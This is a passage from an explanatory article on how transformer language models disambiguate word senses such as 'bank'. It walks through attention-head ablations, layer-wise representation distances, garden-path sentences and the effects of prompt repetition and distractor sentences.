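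In the prompt about John, the default sense is probably financial and "ATM" is associated with the same sense, so either could be responsible for a wrong "yes". A reversed prompt could help separate them: "John needs to deposit a cheque, so he walks over to the bank. Can he catch a trout there?" Here the default sense leads towards the correct answer, and only the association between "trout" and rivers leads towards the wrong one. A model that fails the original prompt but reliably passes the reversed one is more likely to have a problem with its default.

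## How context changes the word's representation

Even if the starting vector for "bank" leans towards finance, the words before it can change that lean. Attention heads bring in the information. In simplified form, one head updates the hidden state of "bank" like this:

$$h'_{\text{bank}} = h_{\text{bank}} + \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, u_j$$

Here αⱼ is the attention weight from "bank" to token *j*, computed with the softmax formula in the first section. The vector *u*ⱼ is what the head would add if it put all its attention on token *j*.

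Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for finance and one for rivers, and that "bank" starts at (0.8, 0.2). Let *u* for "fishing" be (−0.5, +1.0), and let the other tokens add nothing. If "fishing" gets a weight of 0.2, "bank" moves to (0.7, 0.4), and the finance number is still larger. If it gets 0.6, "bank" moves to (0.5, 0.8), and the river number is larger. The two numbers are equal at a weight of 0.4.

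A fairly small improvement in the match between "bank" and "fishing" can make this difference. With the other scores fixed, raising the score inside the softmax by about 1.8 increases the weight from 0.2 to 0.6. A stronger default takes more attention to overcome. If "bank" started at (0.95, 0.05), the two senses would be equal only at a weight of 0.6. A high weight has little effect if the head copies the wrong information. If *u* for "fishing" were (0, 0.1), even a weight of 1 would leave "bank" at (0.8, 0.3).

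No single number in a real hidden state stands for finance, so researchers compare a word's hidden states in different contexts. They then alter particular attention heads to see what changes.

### Marinated lamb and friendly lamb

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, did both with Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". Only the cue differs, and it comes right before the noun, so the model can use it when representing "lamb". The noun has the same position and grammatical role in both sentences.

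Each noun appears in four sentences, two for each sense. That makes six pairs per noun, two with the same sense and four with different senses. In an earlier study, people had rated how related the two uses in each pair were, from 1 for totally unrelated to 5 for the same sense. Rivière and Trott compared these ratings with the cosine distance between the noun's two hidden states, *a* and *b*:

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

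The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If a model separates senses the way people do, pairs with low ratings should have large distances. The researchers measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain.

The 14M model reached an R² of 0.15 in its best layer, and the 410M model reached 0.524. Size helped much less beyond that, and the best result was 0.598, from the 6.9B model. Agreement between human raters corresponds to 0.64. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) used the same measure on monolingual and multilingual models, and again none exceeded human agreement.

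An R² of 0.524 measures how well the model's estimates of how closely senses are related match people's judgments, not the share of words it interprets correctly. A model could distinguish the two senses of every noun and still get a low score if its estimates of how closely the animal and the meat are related differed from people's judgments.

### Heads that attend to the cue

To find out which heads were responsible, Rivière and Trott measured how much each head attended from the noun to the cue. They repeated this on snapshots saved during training, 154 for the 14M model and 20 for the 410M model. A head that helps separate senses should start attending to the cue around when R² rises.

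Two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model fit this description. By the end of training, head 2 gave the cue an average weight of 0.76. R² was close to its final value after 1.4% of training, and the attention of both heads rose at about the same time. The 410M model had more candidates, most of them in layers 1 to 4 and a few near the top.

Since the cue always came directly before the noun, these heads might simply have been attending to the previous token. The researchers checked this by moving the cue, as in "friendly sort of lamb". In the 14M model, head 1 still attended to "friendly", but head 2 mostly switched to "of". Several heads in the 410M model still attended to the cue.

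They also changed the cue's part of speech. In "He swung the bat" the cue is a verb, and in "The pond was drained" it is a noun. The 14M model used almost entirely different heads for verb and noun cues. These heads were mostly in layer 6 and overlapped little with the two heads in layer 3. In the 410M model, some heads attended to the cue in every version. One of them, head 14 in layer 1, also gave the cue more attention than it usually gives the previous token.

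In the prompt about John, six words ("so he walks over to the") separate "fishing" from "bank", compared with two in "friendly sort of lamb", and "fishing" is in a different clause from "bank". A head like head 2 in the small model would mostly attend to "the". The more flexible heads in the 410M model are better candidates for connecting "fishing" with "bank", but nobody has tested them at that distance.

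It is also unclear whether these heads specialise in ambiguous words or connect nouns with their modifiers in general, because Rivière and Trott didn't test unambiguous nouns, such as "pork" in "marinated pork". In the 14M model, the preference for "wooden beam" over "beam wooden" developed at about the same time as the ability to separate senses, which may suggest the more general role.

### Switching heads off

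A head can attend strongly to the cue without contributing to the reading, so Rivière and Trott also used ablation. They set a head's query and key matrices to zero, which makes its attention independent of the tokens' content. The head still copies information from the tokens it attends to, so this tests only how it selects tokens. For comparison, they also ablated heads in the same layer that had attended less to the cue.

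In the best layer of the 14M model, ablating one or both of the two candidate heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than ablating the comparison heads, on average over training. This extra loss was about a fifth of the intact model's R². It rose to about a third when the researchers replaced the matrices with their values from the first training step instead of zeros.

In the 410M model, they ablated six heads that had done well across the earlier tests. The extra loss averaged only about 0.001 across all layers, and they found none in the last layer, which was the best. In absolute terms, ablation hurt the small model about 30 times as much.

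Part of this difference comes from the number of heads. The 14M model has 24 and the 410M model has 384, so removing one head from the small model removes the same share as removing 16 from the larger one. The researchers also chose the six heads because those heads attended to many kinds of cue, and other heads may have a larger effect in sentences like "She liked the marinated lamb".

Still, the results by layer suggest that the larger model can compensate for the loss of the candidate heads. Ablating them had its clearest effect in the first twelve layers, and by the final layers it had no more effect than ablating the comparison heads. Information about the cue probably reached the noun by another route, such as through other heads with overlapping functions.

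### Why it is hard to blame one head

The two-number example shows why redundancy complicates a diagnosis. Suppose three heads each give "fishing" a weight of 0.3, and each adds the same vector as before. Together they move "bank" from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.35, 1.1). Without one of them, "bank" is at (0.5, 0.8), and the river value is still larger. Without two, it is at (0.65, 0.5), and the finance value is larger. Each head looks unnecessary when it is the only one removed, although the model needs at least two of them to favor the river meaning.

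If a model misreads "bank" in the sentence about John, an attention head at "bank" that did not attend to "fishing" may have had nothing to do with the error. Other heads may have copied the cue, and the failure may lie in a later layer. To show that the head caused the error, a researcher would have to make it attend to "fishing" and show that the answer changes. Even then, the extra information about fishing might only have made up for a fault elsewhere.

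A head's role can also change during training. In the 14M model, ablating head 1 did more damage early in training and ablating head 2 did more later. Rivière and Trott also examined nine other versions of the 14M model, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The head that attended most to the cue was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

The leading models of 2026 are much larger than 410M parameters and may have even more overlap between heads, but a comparison of two small models is weak evidence that overlap increases with model size.

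### Following the word through the layers

Heads in many layers can update "bank", so its two senses may be further apart after some layers than after others. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B by putting each ambiguous word in two sentences and calculating the cosine distance between the word's two hidden states after every layer.

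They also used activation patching. They took the word's hidden state from one sentence, inserted it at the same layer and position in the other, and ran the remaining layers. Then they checked how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the hidden state came from.

The table gives their results for homonyms. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and the ranges cover swaps in both directions.

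| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama, distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, matching predictions | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama, matching predictions | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen, matching predictions | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

In all three models, the two uses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then drew closer. In Qwen, the distance rose again in the last layer. Polysemes followed the same pattern.

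In all three models, the two predictions for the next token differed most in the late layers. To see what each layer would predict, Scott and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer. They compared the two predictions with KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they differ. In GPT-2, the divergence rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in the late ones. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers keep the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance only partly captures.

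Some of the rise in KL divergence may reflect growing confidence rather than growing disagreement. Suppose word A has a probability of 60% and word B 40% in one context, and the reverse in the other. The divergence is about 0.08. If the probabilities shift to 99% and 1%, the divergence rises to about 4.5, even though the more likely word in each context is still the same.

### Cues that come after the word

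One of the paper's examples, "I went to the bank for money" paired with "I went to the bank for fishing", can't test the ambiguous word because the sentences are identical up to and including "bank". Under a causal mask, the hidden state at "bank" is therefore the same in both sentences at every layer, so the distance between the two states is 0 and swapping them changes nothing.

This pair isn't in the supplementary lists of sentences, so it did not produce the results. For the swaps, Scott and colleagues used "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", and only with GPT-2 and Llama. In both sentences, the cue comes before "bank". The sentences in every homonym pair listed for the swaps differ before the ambiguous word, so this objection doesn't undermine the swap results.

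The list for the distance measurements contains a few such pairs. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" remained in it for all three models, as did "They have a cast for acting" and "They have a cast for healing". For GPT-2 and Llama, a pair beginning "The crane waded" and "The crane lifted" also remained. These pairs have a distance of 0 throughout and are only a few of the more than 150 homonym pairs per model, so they lower the average slightly but can't explain the rise and fall in distance.

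But they do show a weakness in how the researchers selected pairs. A pair was supposed to qualify only if the model made clearly different predictions in the two contexts. Directly after "pen", the predictions for writing and for pigs must be identical. Unless the list contains errors, the check must have used a later position, perhaps the end of the sentence. A pair could therefore pass even if the ambiguous word's hidden states didn't differ in sense.

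Many other pairs have the same problem in a weaker form. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", so the hidden state of "bank" contains nothing about a river. The distance between this hidden state and the one for "bank" in the matching sentence, "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", is real, but it compares a bank in almost no context with a bank that someone needs to visit. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) advises against treating low separation in a causal model as weak sensitivity to context unless the study controls for the word's position.

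Grammar is a further complication, and it affects the swaps too. Many pairs compare a noun with a verb, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". Different words tend to follow nouns and verbs, so a pair can pass the check for different predictions even when the word's meaning hardly changes. For example, the pair "We make a duplicate copy of the key" and "We need to duplicate these results" was kept for the swaps in all three models.

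### What the swaps can show

The match of about 95% after late swaps is weak evidence about word senses, because a result like this is close to inevitable. Scott and colleagues don't state where in the sentence they read the predictions. They probably read them at the ambiguous word, because a swap in the last layers has little or no chance to affect later tokens. The model computes its prediction at that word entirely from the token's final hidden state, so replacing this vector replaces the prediction, whether or not the word is ambiguous. A swap a few layers earlier leaves only those few layers to bring back the original context.

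After a swap in the middle layers, 66% to 79% of the top predictions matched the source sentence, so the word's hidden state already contained much of the context that mattered for the next token. Swaps in the early layers, where 23% to 34% matched, may have had little or no effect, because two sentences can share some top predictions without any swap. The researchers allowed an overlap of up to 40% when they chose the sentence pairs.

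These results also concern the token right after the ambiguous word, whereas the question about John comes later. Replacing the hidden state of "bank" after the last layer wouldn't change the answer about the ATM, because no attention layers would remain to carry the new vector to the question. A swap could have much effect only before or during the critical window, when the question's tokens take in information from "bank".

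Scott and colleagues also zeroed the hidden state at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this at an early layer removed nearly all the distance between the two uses of a word. In Llama, it removed at most about 14% of the distance at any depth, but nearly all the difference between the model's predictions. The researchers found no clear explanation for this contrast in the models' designs. The method isn't well suited to measuring what one layer contributes, because zeroing a hidden state also deletes the starting vector and everything that earlier layers added.

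### How much of the distance is about sense

The same word can have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to its sense, such as its position or the topic of the sentence. Scott and colleagues tested the effect of word order in Llama by measuring the hidden states of words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The table compares the median distances.

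| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Same words in reordered sentences | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |
| Difference | 0.370 | 0.323 | 0.292 |

At every layer, the distance between homonyms was greater than the distance for reordered sentences, so word order alone doesn't explain the homonyms' separation. But the distance for reordered sentences also peaked in the middle layers. Subtracting it leaves a separation between homonyms that is greatest in the early layers and then declines.

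This subtraction is only a rough correction. The reordered sentences reuse nearly the same words, so they don't show how much the distance grows when the topic changes but the sense stays the same. Two sentences about riverbanks with different vocabulary would be a better comparison, but the study has no such pairs.

Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, did include them. They selected 100 English homonyms and had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of two senses. Then they calculated a disambiguation score for every layer:

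$$D = (S_{\text{same}} - B_{\text{same}}) - (S_{\text{cross}} - B_{\text{cross}})$$

*S* is the average similarity, measured as an angle in degrees, between two uses of a homonym in either the same sense or different senses. *B*, the similarity between random words from the same sentences, corrects for hidden states being alike in general. A score of 0 means that uses with different senses are no further apart than uses with the same sense.

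| Model | Best layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14 of 36 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |

The early peak in Llama-3.2-3B agrees better with the corrected distances than with the raw ones. The Qwen models show the rise and later fall that Scott and colleagues describe, but GPT-2 XL separates senses best in its final layer. Sense separation therefore doesn't always peak in the middle layers, and researchers have to measure the depth at which "bank" becomes clearly financial or riverside in each model.

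Ma and colleagues also found that models separated senses better when they were different parts of speech, as with "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb. In English, this advantage nearly always peaked at an earlier layer than the overall score. Some of the early separation may therefore reflect grammar. Both senses of "bank" in the prompt about John are nouns, so the model can't use part of speech to tell them apart.

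### Why the distance can fall in late layers

In *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested a 32-layer version of Llama 2, an open model, on the Word-in-Context test. Instead of asking the model whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, they counted the meanings as the same if the word's two hidden states were similar enough. Accuracy peaked early, at 63.6% in layer 11, and then declined.

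Missing context doesn't explain the decline. The researchers entered each sentence twice and used the word's representation from the second copy, which could draw on the whole sentence. Accuracy rose to 68.1% but still peaked early, at layer 8.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the late layers mainly predict the next token. To test this, they used the hidden state of the word before the ambiguous one, again in the second copy. In "the bank of the river", that word is "the", where the model has to predict "bank". Accuracy with this hidden state kept improving towards the final layers. So in the late layers, the hidden state of "bank" may contain less about the bank itself and more about what could come next.

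Hidden states can move closer together in the late layers and still put the pairs in the right order, so this is consistent with the results for Pythia, whose 410M model matched human ratings best in its last layer. That match was measured with R², which would stay the same if every distance in a layer were halved, because the regression adjusts for scale.

### The limits of cosine distance

Cosine distance can also hide a difference in sense when all hidden states share a large component. In the two-number example, the starting vector (0.8, 0.2) and the riverside vector (0.5, 0.8) have a cosine distance of 0.28. If both vectors also had a third number, 5, the distance would fall below 0.01. The numbers for finance and rivers would be unchanged, so a later layer that uses only those two would process the word exactly as before.

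Real models have this problem to varying degrees. Their hidden states often crowd into a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy. When Liu and colleagues corrected for it by standardising the hidden states, their best accuracy with a single copy of the sentence rose from 60.9% to 63.6%. Scott and colleagues used uncorrected distances, so GPT-2's middle-layer distance of 0.22 may reflect as clear a separation of senses as Llama's 0.55.

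Cosine distance also gives every direction equal weight, but later layers may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. A small change in the word's representation can therefore affect the model's answer more than a large one.

This may help explain a puzzling result in *Lost in Disambiguation* (2024). The study asked chat models to rate how similar a word's meanings were in two sentences, and compared the ratings with the cosine similarity of the word's hidden states. The models' ratings correlated moderately with human ratings but not with the cosine similarities. Scott and colleagues think this could be because senses converge in late layers. Alternatively, the models may have hardly used those hidden states for their ratings, since the position where a model writes its rating can attend directly to the cues in both sentences.

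A small cosine distance between two uses of "bank" is therefore poor evidence that a model has confused them. Scott and colleagues suggest training a classifier to identify the sense from the hidden state at each layer. This would show whether the hidden state contains information about the sense, even when the distance is small, but it wouldn't show that the model uses that information.

Swapping hidden states between paired sentences could test that, if the pairs avoid the problems above. For example, a researcher could take "John is going fishing, so he walks over to the bank" and "John is getting cash, so he walks over to the bank", follow each with the question about the ATM, and exchange the hidden states of "bank" at each layer. If the answer changed, the model would have been using the sense stored at "bank". If it stayed the same, the model might have relied on "fishing" or "cash"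 directly, or on a later token that had already combined the cue with "bank".

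## When the cue comes after the word

In "He fished from the bank", the cue "fished" comes before "bank", so attention heads can add information about fishing to the hidden state of "bank". In "The bank was steep and muddy", the cue "steep and muddy" comes after "bank", and the causal mask prevents it from affecting that hidden state at any layer. If the model favours the financial meaning by default, the cue can't correct this at "bank" itself.

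The model can still understand the sentence, because later tokens can combine the word with the cue. In a lower layer, a head at "muddy" can attend to "bank" and copy its mixture of senses into the hidden state of "muddy", which also contains the information that something is muddy. The feed-forward block at "muddy" can then use both to strengthen the riverside sense and weaken the financial one. If the next sentence is "Can you withdraw cash there?", a head at the question can attend to "muddy" in a higher layer and retrieve the riverbank sense. Alternatively, the question's tokens can attend to "bank" and "muddy" separately and combine them there.

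The first route works only if the "muddy" token has combined the two before the question's tokens attend to it. A late cue can therefore cause the same kind of delay as an early one, but at a different token.

A late cue also leaves two conflicting versions of the bank in the context. In the earlier example with two numbers, one for finance and one for rivers, "bank" started at (0.8, 0.2), and with a late cue it stays there. Suppose "muddy" reaches (0.1, 0.9) after combining the word with the cue. A head at the question that attends equally to both retrieves (0.45, 0.55), which is slightly more river than finance. If it gives "bank" 70% of its attention, it retrieves (0.59, 0.41), which is more finance than river. The two senses are equal when "bank" gets about 57%.

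### Models that can look ahead

BERT has no causal mask, so "bank" can attend to "muddy" from the first layer, and every later layer can refine the result. BERT learns by filling in hidden words and isn't designed to write text one token at a time as a chatbot does.

In a study of "may" and "must" by Başar and colleagues, RoBERTa, a model of the same type as BERT, recognised the rarer sense of each word in single sentences far more often than GPT-2 and Pythia did. The researchers attribute this to RoBERTa being able to use the words after the verb, such as "be" in "must be" and "have" in "may have". But RoBERTa was also trained differently from the other two, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

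Their four small models allow a fairer comparison. Two learned from speech to children and two from the same amount of Wikipedia text. In each pair, only one model can use later words. The table gives the percentage of sentences each model classified correctly when given no preceding sentences.

| | Debates and subtitles, "may" | Debates and subtitles, "must" | Speech to children, "may" | Speech to children, "must" |
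|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-speech model, looks ahead | 86 | 76 | 82 | 83 |
| Child-speech model, causal | 88 | 76 | 70 | 74 |
| Wikipedia model, looks ahead | 94 | 77 | 76 | 89 |
| Wikipedia model, causal | 93 | 76 | 67 | 74 |

Looking ahead made almost no difference for the debates and subtitles, but it added 9 to 15 points for the speech to children. One possible reason is that the average utterance in the speech recordings has fewer than four words, so there is often little context before "may" or "must". The results for "must" are more reliable here, because there were 296 sentences with "must" and only 32 with "may".

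Removing the mask from an existing model can also do some harm. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Llama that other researchers had retrained to attend in both directions. They took the hidden state of each word in a five-word sentence and trained a classifier to predict a property of one target word from it, such as whether the subject was animate. With the ordinary Llama, the classifier did badly when it used a word before the target, while with BERT it did well from every position.

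The retrained Llama resembled BERT in this respect, but it had become worse at using earlier words. When the target was the subject, accuracy fell as the classifier used words further to the right of the target. Further training to give similar texts similar vectors largely removed this weakness. The properties tested stay mostly the same from one sentence to the next, so this part of the study is about access to context, not choosing a sense.

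### Garden-path sentences

The best-studied cases of late information in language models are garden-path sentences, in which the first reading of the grammar turns out to be wrong. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" looks like the object of "hunted" until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause.

These sentences are ambiguous in syntax, not word sense. "Deer" means the same animal in both readings, and only its grammatical role changes. They also usually provide more evidence for the wrong reading than "The bank" does, because "hunted" makes an object likely, whereas "The" gives no reason to expect a financial institution. In both cases, the model computes a hidden state before the decisive word and can't revise it afterwards.

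People slow down when they reach the decisive word, and models give it a lower probability than they would in an unambiguous sentence. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, cite measurements for one type of garden path. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the decisive word and the two words after it. GPT-2's surprisal for the same three words rose by about 4 bits, making them roughly 16 times less likely. People slow down more than the models' surprisal predicts.

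### Repairing the first reading or computing a new one

When a model reaches "ran", it could select or override parts of what it computed for "the deer", or it could work out the structure again from the words. Psychologists call the first process repair and the second reanalysis. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for both in two open models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b.

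The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features that are each active on only a few inputs. Some features in Pythia responded to subjects, some to objects and some to the ends of clauses. To check that the model used these features, the researchers gave it fragments like "After the politician signed the bill", which it normally preferred to continue as if the politician had signed the bill. When they switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the end-of-clause features to match, the model's preference reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

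Before the decisive word, Pythia represented both readings at once, even when it preferred one. More than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous fragments. A separate classifier trained to recover grammatical structure from the hidden states also gave both readings some probability.

Hanna and Mueller asked yes-or-no questions about complete sentences to find out what happens after the decisive word. One of their examples is "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. The right answer is yes to "Did the boy smile?" and no to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Pythia did no better than guessing, while Gemma got 83% right for one type of garden path and 71% for another. The researchers therefore analysed only Gemma's answers.

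If Gemma were repairing its first reading, the features behind its answers should include those that had represented that reading. The two groups of features overlapped by 0% for one type of sentence and 0.2% for the other, and changing the earlier features barely affected the answers. But Gemma didn't seem to build a new grammatical reading either. The most influential features mostly promoted "yes" or "no" in general, and some responded to phrases of agreement such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma was neither repairing its reading nor reanalyzing the sentence as people do.

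This is reasonable evidence against extensive repair in one small model, but the analysis could easily have missed a weaker form because it kept only the features with the largest estimated effects. The researchers note that a near-complete account of Gemma's next-word predictions would take more than 1,000 features. Gemma also scored only 71% on ordinary yes-or-no questions, so some of its garden-path errors may have had nothing to do with grammar.

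### An abandoned reading still affects later text

A study from October 2026 found clearer signs that the first reading persists. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model saw a garden-path sentence followed by the start of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed". Ding then measured how strongly the model preferred to continue with "the baby" as the object of "washed" instead of adding a comma and starting a new clause:

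$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

If the reading in which the man hunted the deer persists, it should raise *L*. But a garden-path sentence also lacks a comma, and the model might just copy that habit. Ding therefore compared four versions of the first sentence:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}}) - (L_{\text{hunted,}} - L_{\text{slept,}})$$

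The subscripts show the verb in the first sentence and whether a comma follows it. "Slept" can't take "the deer" as its object. The two sentences in each bracket have the same punctuation, and both brackets compare the same verbs, so *A* measures what is specific to a sentence that first suggests an object and then rules it out.

*A* was positive in all 22 models tested and averaged 0.72 in natural-log units, so the first sentence roughly doubled the odds of the object reading relative to those predicted from the controls. This effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. In text that the models wrote themselves, the effect raised the share of continuations with an object by an average of 5 percentage points in 12 models.

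Ding used activation patching in nine models to find which words carry the abandoned reading into later text. Ding first replaced the hidden states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where "the deer" is a subject from the start. This left 37% of the effect on average, and almost none in the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. When Ding instead replaced the hidden states of "ran into the woods", the whole effect remained. Most of the abandoned reading therefore came directly from the hidden states of "the deer", which the models had computed before reaching "ran".

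In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, replacing the states of "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers made no difference, so later tokens must have used those states in lower layers. A further control took the replacement states from the same garden-path sentence with an extra sentence in front. These states still represented the deer as an object, and 70% to 111% of the effect remained. The reading in the states therefore mattered, rather than the disturbance of replacing them.

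The models also adapted to the correct structure. When the resolution of one garden path had higher surprisal, the next garden path tended to have lower surprisal. One sentence can therefore leave traces of both readings in the context, at different tokens.

These results don't show that the abandoned reading causes wrong answers. Ding also asked models questions like "Did the man hunt the deer?", and they wrongly answered yes much more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that produced more of these errors didn't have a stronger effect on later text, with correlations from −0.30 to 0.15 in the ten models that could answer simple control questions. This may also be why the results differ from Hanna and Mueller's, since Hanna and Mueller studied answers and Ding used patching to study how models continue a new sentence.

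### From grammar to word senses

No published study seems to have compared a model's answers when the same cue comes before an ambiguous word and when it comes after. The swapping experiments by Scott and colleagues don't make this comparison, because the cue comes first in their pairs.

Regneri and colleagues came somewhat closer with their artificial words. They added a word that settled the sense of a homonym such as "structalade" and measured how the hidden state changed at the end of the sentence. The last token can draw on both the word and the cue, so it is a sensible place to measure, but it can't show whether their order matters. When they did the same with artificial general terms, adding a more specific word changed nothing. They suggest that a model may have to resolve a homonym but can leave a general term vague.

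Ding's experiment with corrected statements is also closer to the problem of meaning. The models read texts like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday" and then had to complete "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of nine models, the original statement still made the odds of Thursday against Monday about 2 to 10 times as high as in a text where Thursday was the day of a different event. A model could show this effect and still answer Monday nearly every time.

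In six of the nine models, the old value influenced the answer through tokens after the original statement, including the correction itself. In the other three, which again included Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, much or all of that influence came directly from the original statement.

By analogy, a model answering a question about "The bank was steep and muddy" could still draw on the financial sense of "bank" after "muddy" has ruled it out. In the garden-path study, the effect was larger when the model had more strongly predicted an object, so the risk might be greatest for words with a strong default sense. But the risk probably isn't large for the leading models, because the cue often comes after the word in ordinary text, and the best models still chose the right broad sense for nearly 99% of the words in lexEN.

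Ding's method could test this directly. One version could be "John went fishing and walked to the bank", and the other "John walked to the bank and went fishing", with neutral words added so that "bank" has the same position in both. Each would end with the question about the ATM. If models made more errors with the late cue, a researcher could replace the hidden states of "bank" with those from the early-cue version. If the errors then disappeared, the unrevised states of "bank" would be the likely cause.

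### Repeating the text

A causal model can get around the mask if the text appears twice. In "The bank was steep and muddy. The bank was steep and muddy", the second "bank" can attend to all six words of the first copy. Its cue now comes before it, so the heads that handle early cues can use it to resolve the word's meaning. But the first "bank" remains in the context with its old hidden states, and the tokens of a later question can still attend to it.

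*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha et al., 2024) tests whether the second copy of a repeated text picks up information from later words. An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, for uses such as search. It is often made by averaging the hidden states of all the tokens. With a causal model, this can make the embeddings of "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" too similar, because the hidden states for "She loves summer" are identical in both.

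The researchers gave Mistral-7B sets of three sentences with the same opening words: an original, one whose second half paraphrased the original's, and one with an unrelated ending. They entered each sentence twice and averaged the model's representations of only the opening words in the second copy. The paraphrase's average was usually closer to the original's than the unrelated sentence's was. Since the opening words were the same, the difference must have come from the words after them.

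Repetition also raised scores on a large embedding benchmark by more than 9% when the models had no special training for the task, but by only about 0.7% after such training. The benchmark covers tasks such as search, clustering and sentence similarity, but not word sense.

One experiment with repeated input did measure word sense. In the Word-in-Context test of Llama 2 described in the previous section, entering each sentence twice raised accuracy by about five percentage points. We would expect a gain if some cues came after the word, but nobody reported it separately for early and late cues. The test also used the model's hidden states, not its answers.

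The broadest evidence on answers to ordinary prompts comes from a Google study, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), which gave seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each prompt either once or twice. It used seven benchmarks, three of them run in two different orders, for a total of 70 comparisons. Repetition helped significantly in 47 and hurt significantly in none. The threshold was lenient (*p* < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.

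Two results suggest that access to later text was part of the reason. Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, so that a model given a single copy had to process the options before it reached the question. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated one didn't help. The largest reported gain was on a task the researchers designed to suit the method, giving the 25th name in a list of 50, where the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21% to 97%. None of the benchmarks measured word sense.

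In recent models, some of the benefit of repeating a text may come from the extra tokens and not from a second look at the text. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer maths problems immediately. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained irrelevant filler, such as a row of numbers, and repeating the problem had a similar effect. Filler contains no information about the problem, but its tokens give the model more hidden states in which to compute.

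Repeating the prompt also does little for models that write out their reasoning before answering. Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in 28 comparisons, and repetition helped in five, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. They note that such reasoning often begins by restating the prompt anyway.

A useful experiment on ambiguous words would compare a single prompt, a repeated prompt and a prompt with filler as long as the repetition, each with the cue placed before or after the word. If repetition helps by giving the model access to the cue when it processes the word, it should help mainly when the cue comes after, and filler should not help in either case. If repetition helps by allowing extra computation, filler should help about as much.

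## How irrelevant text disturbs the reading

Irrelevant sentences can stop a model from using a cue, although irrelevant filler slightly improved Claude Opus 4.5's answers to maths problems. Lepori and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model from 2024, on questions about ambiguous words. It answered almost perfectly without irrelevant text. With three random Wikipedia sentences in the prompt, its score fell to 50% in the condition the researchers chose for closer study.

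### The question-pair test

The researchers took 20 ambiguous words, including "bank", "seal" and "spring", from an existing dataset and wrote two cues for each, one per sense. For "bank", one cue mentions a fishing rod and the other a deposit. They inserted zero to five distractors, which are random sentences unrelated to the question. They drew three different sets of distractors for each word and cue, so every condition has 20 × 2 × 3 = 120 question pairs. The table shows one full prompt, in order.

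| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Please answer succinctly." |
| Distractor | "Family Edopidae." |
| Distractor | "Churchill, Ward (Winter Spring 2003)." |
| Cue | "I am at the zoo." |
| Distractor | A sentence about a semi-final between Butler and Michigan State |
| Ambiguous word | "I see a seal." |
| Question | "Is it an emblem?" |

The correct answer is no. Some distractors are only fragments, and one in another prompt is just "Mr."

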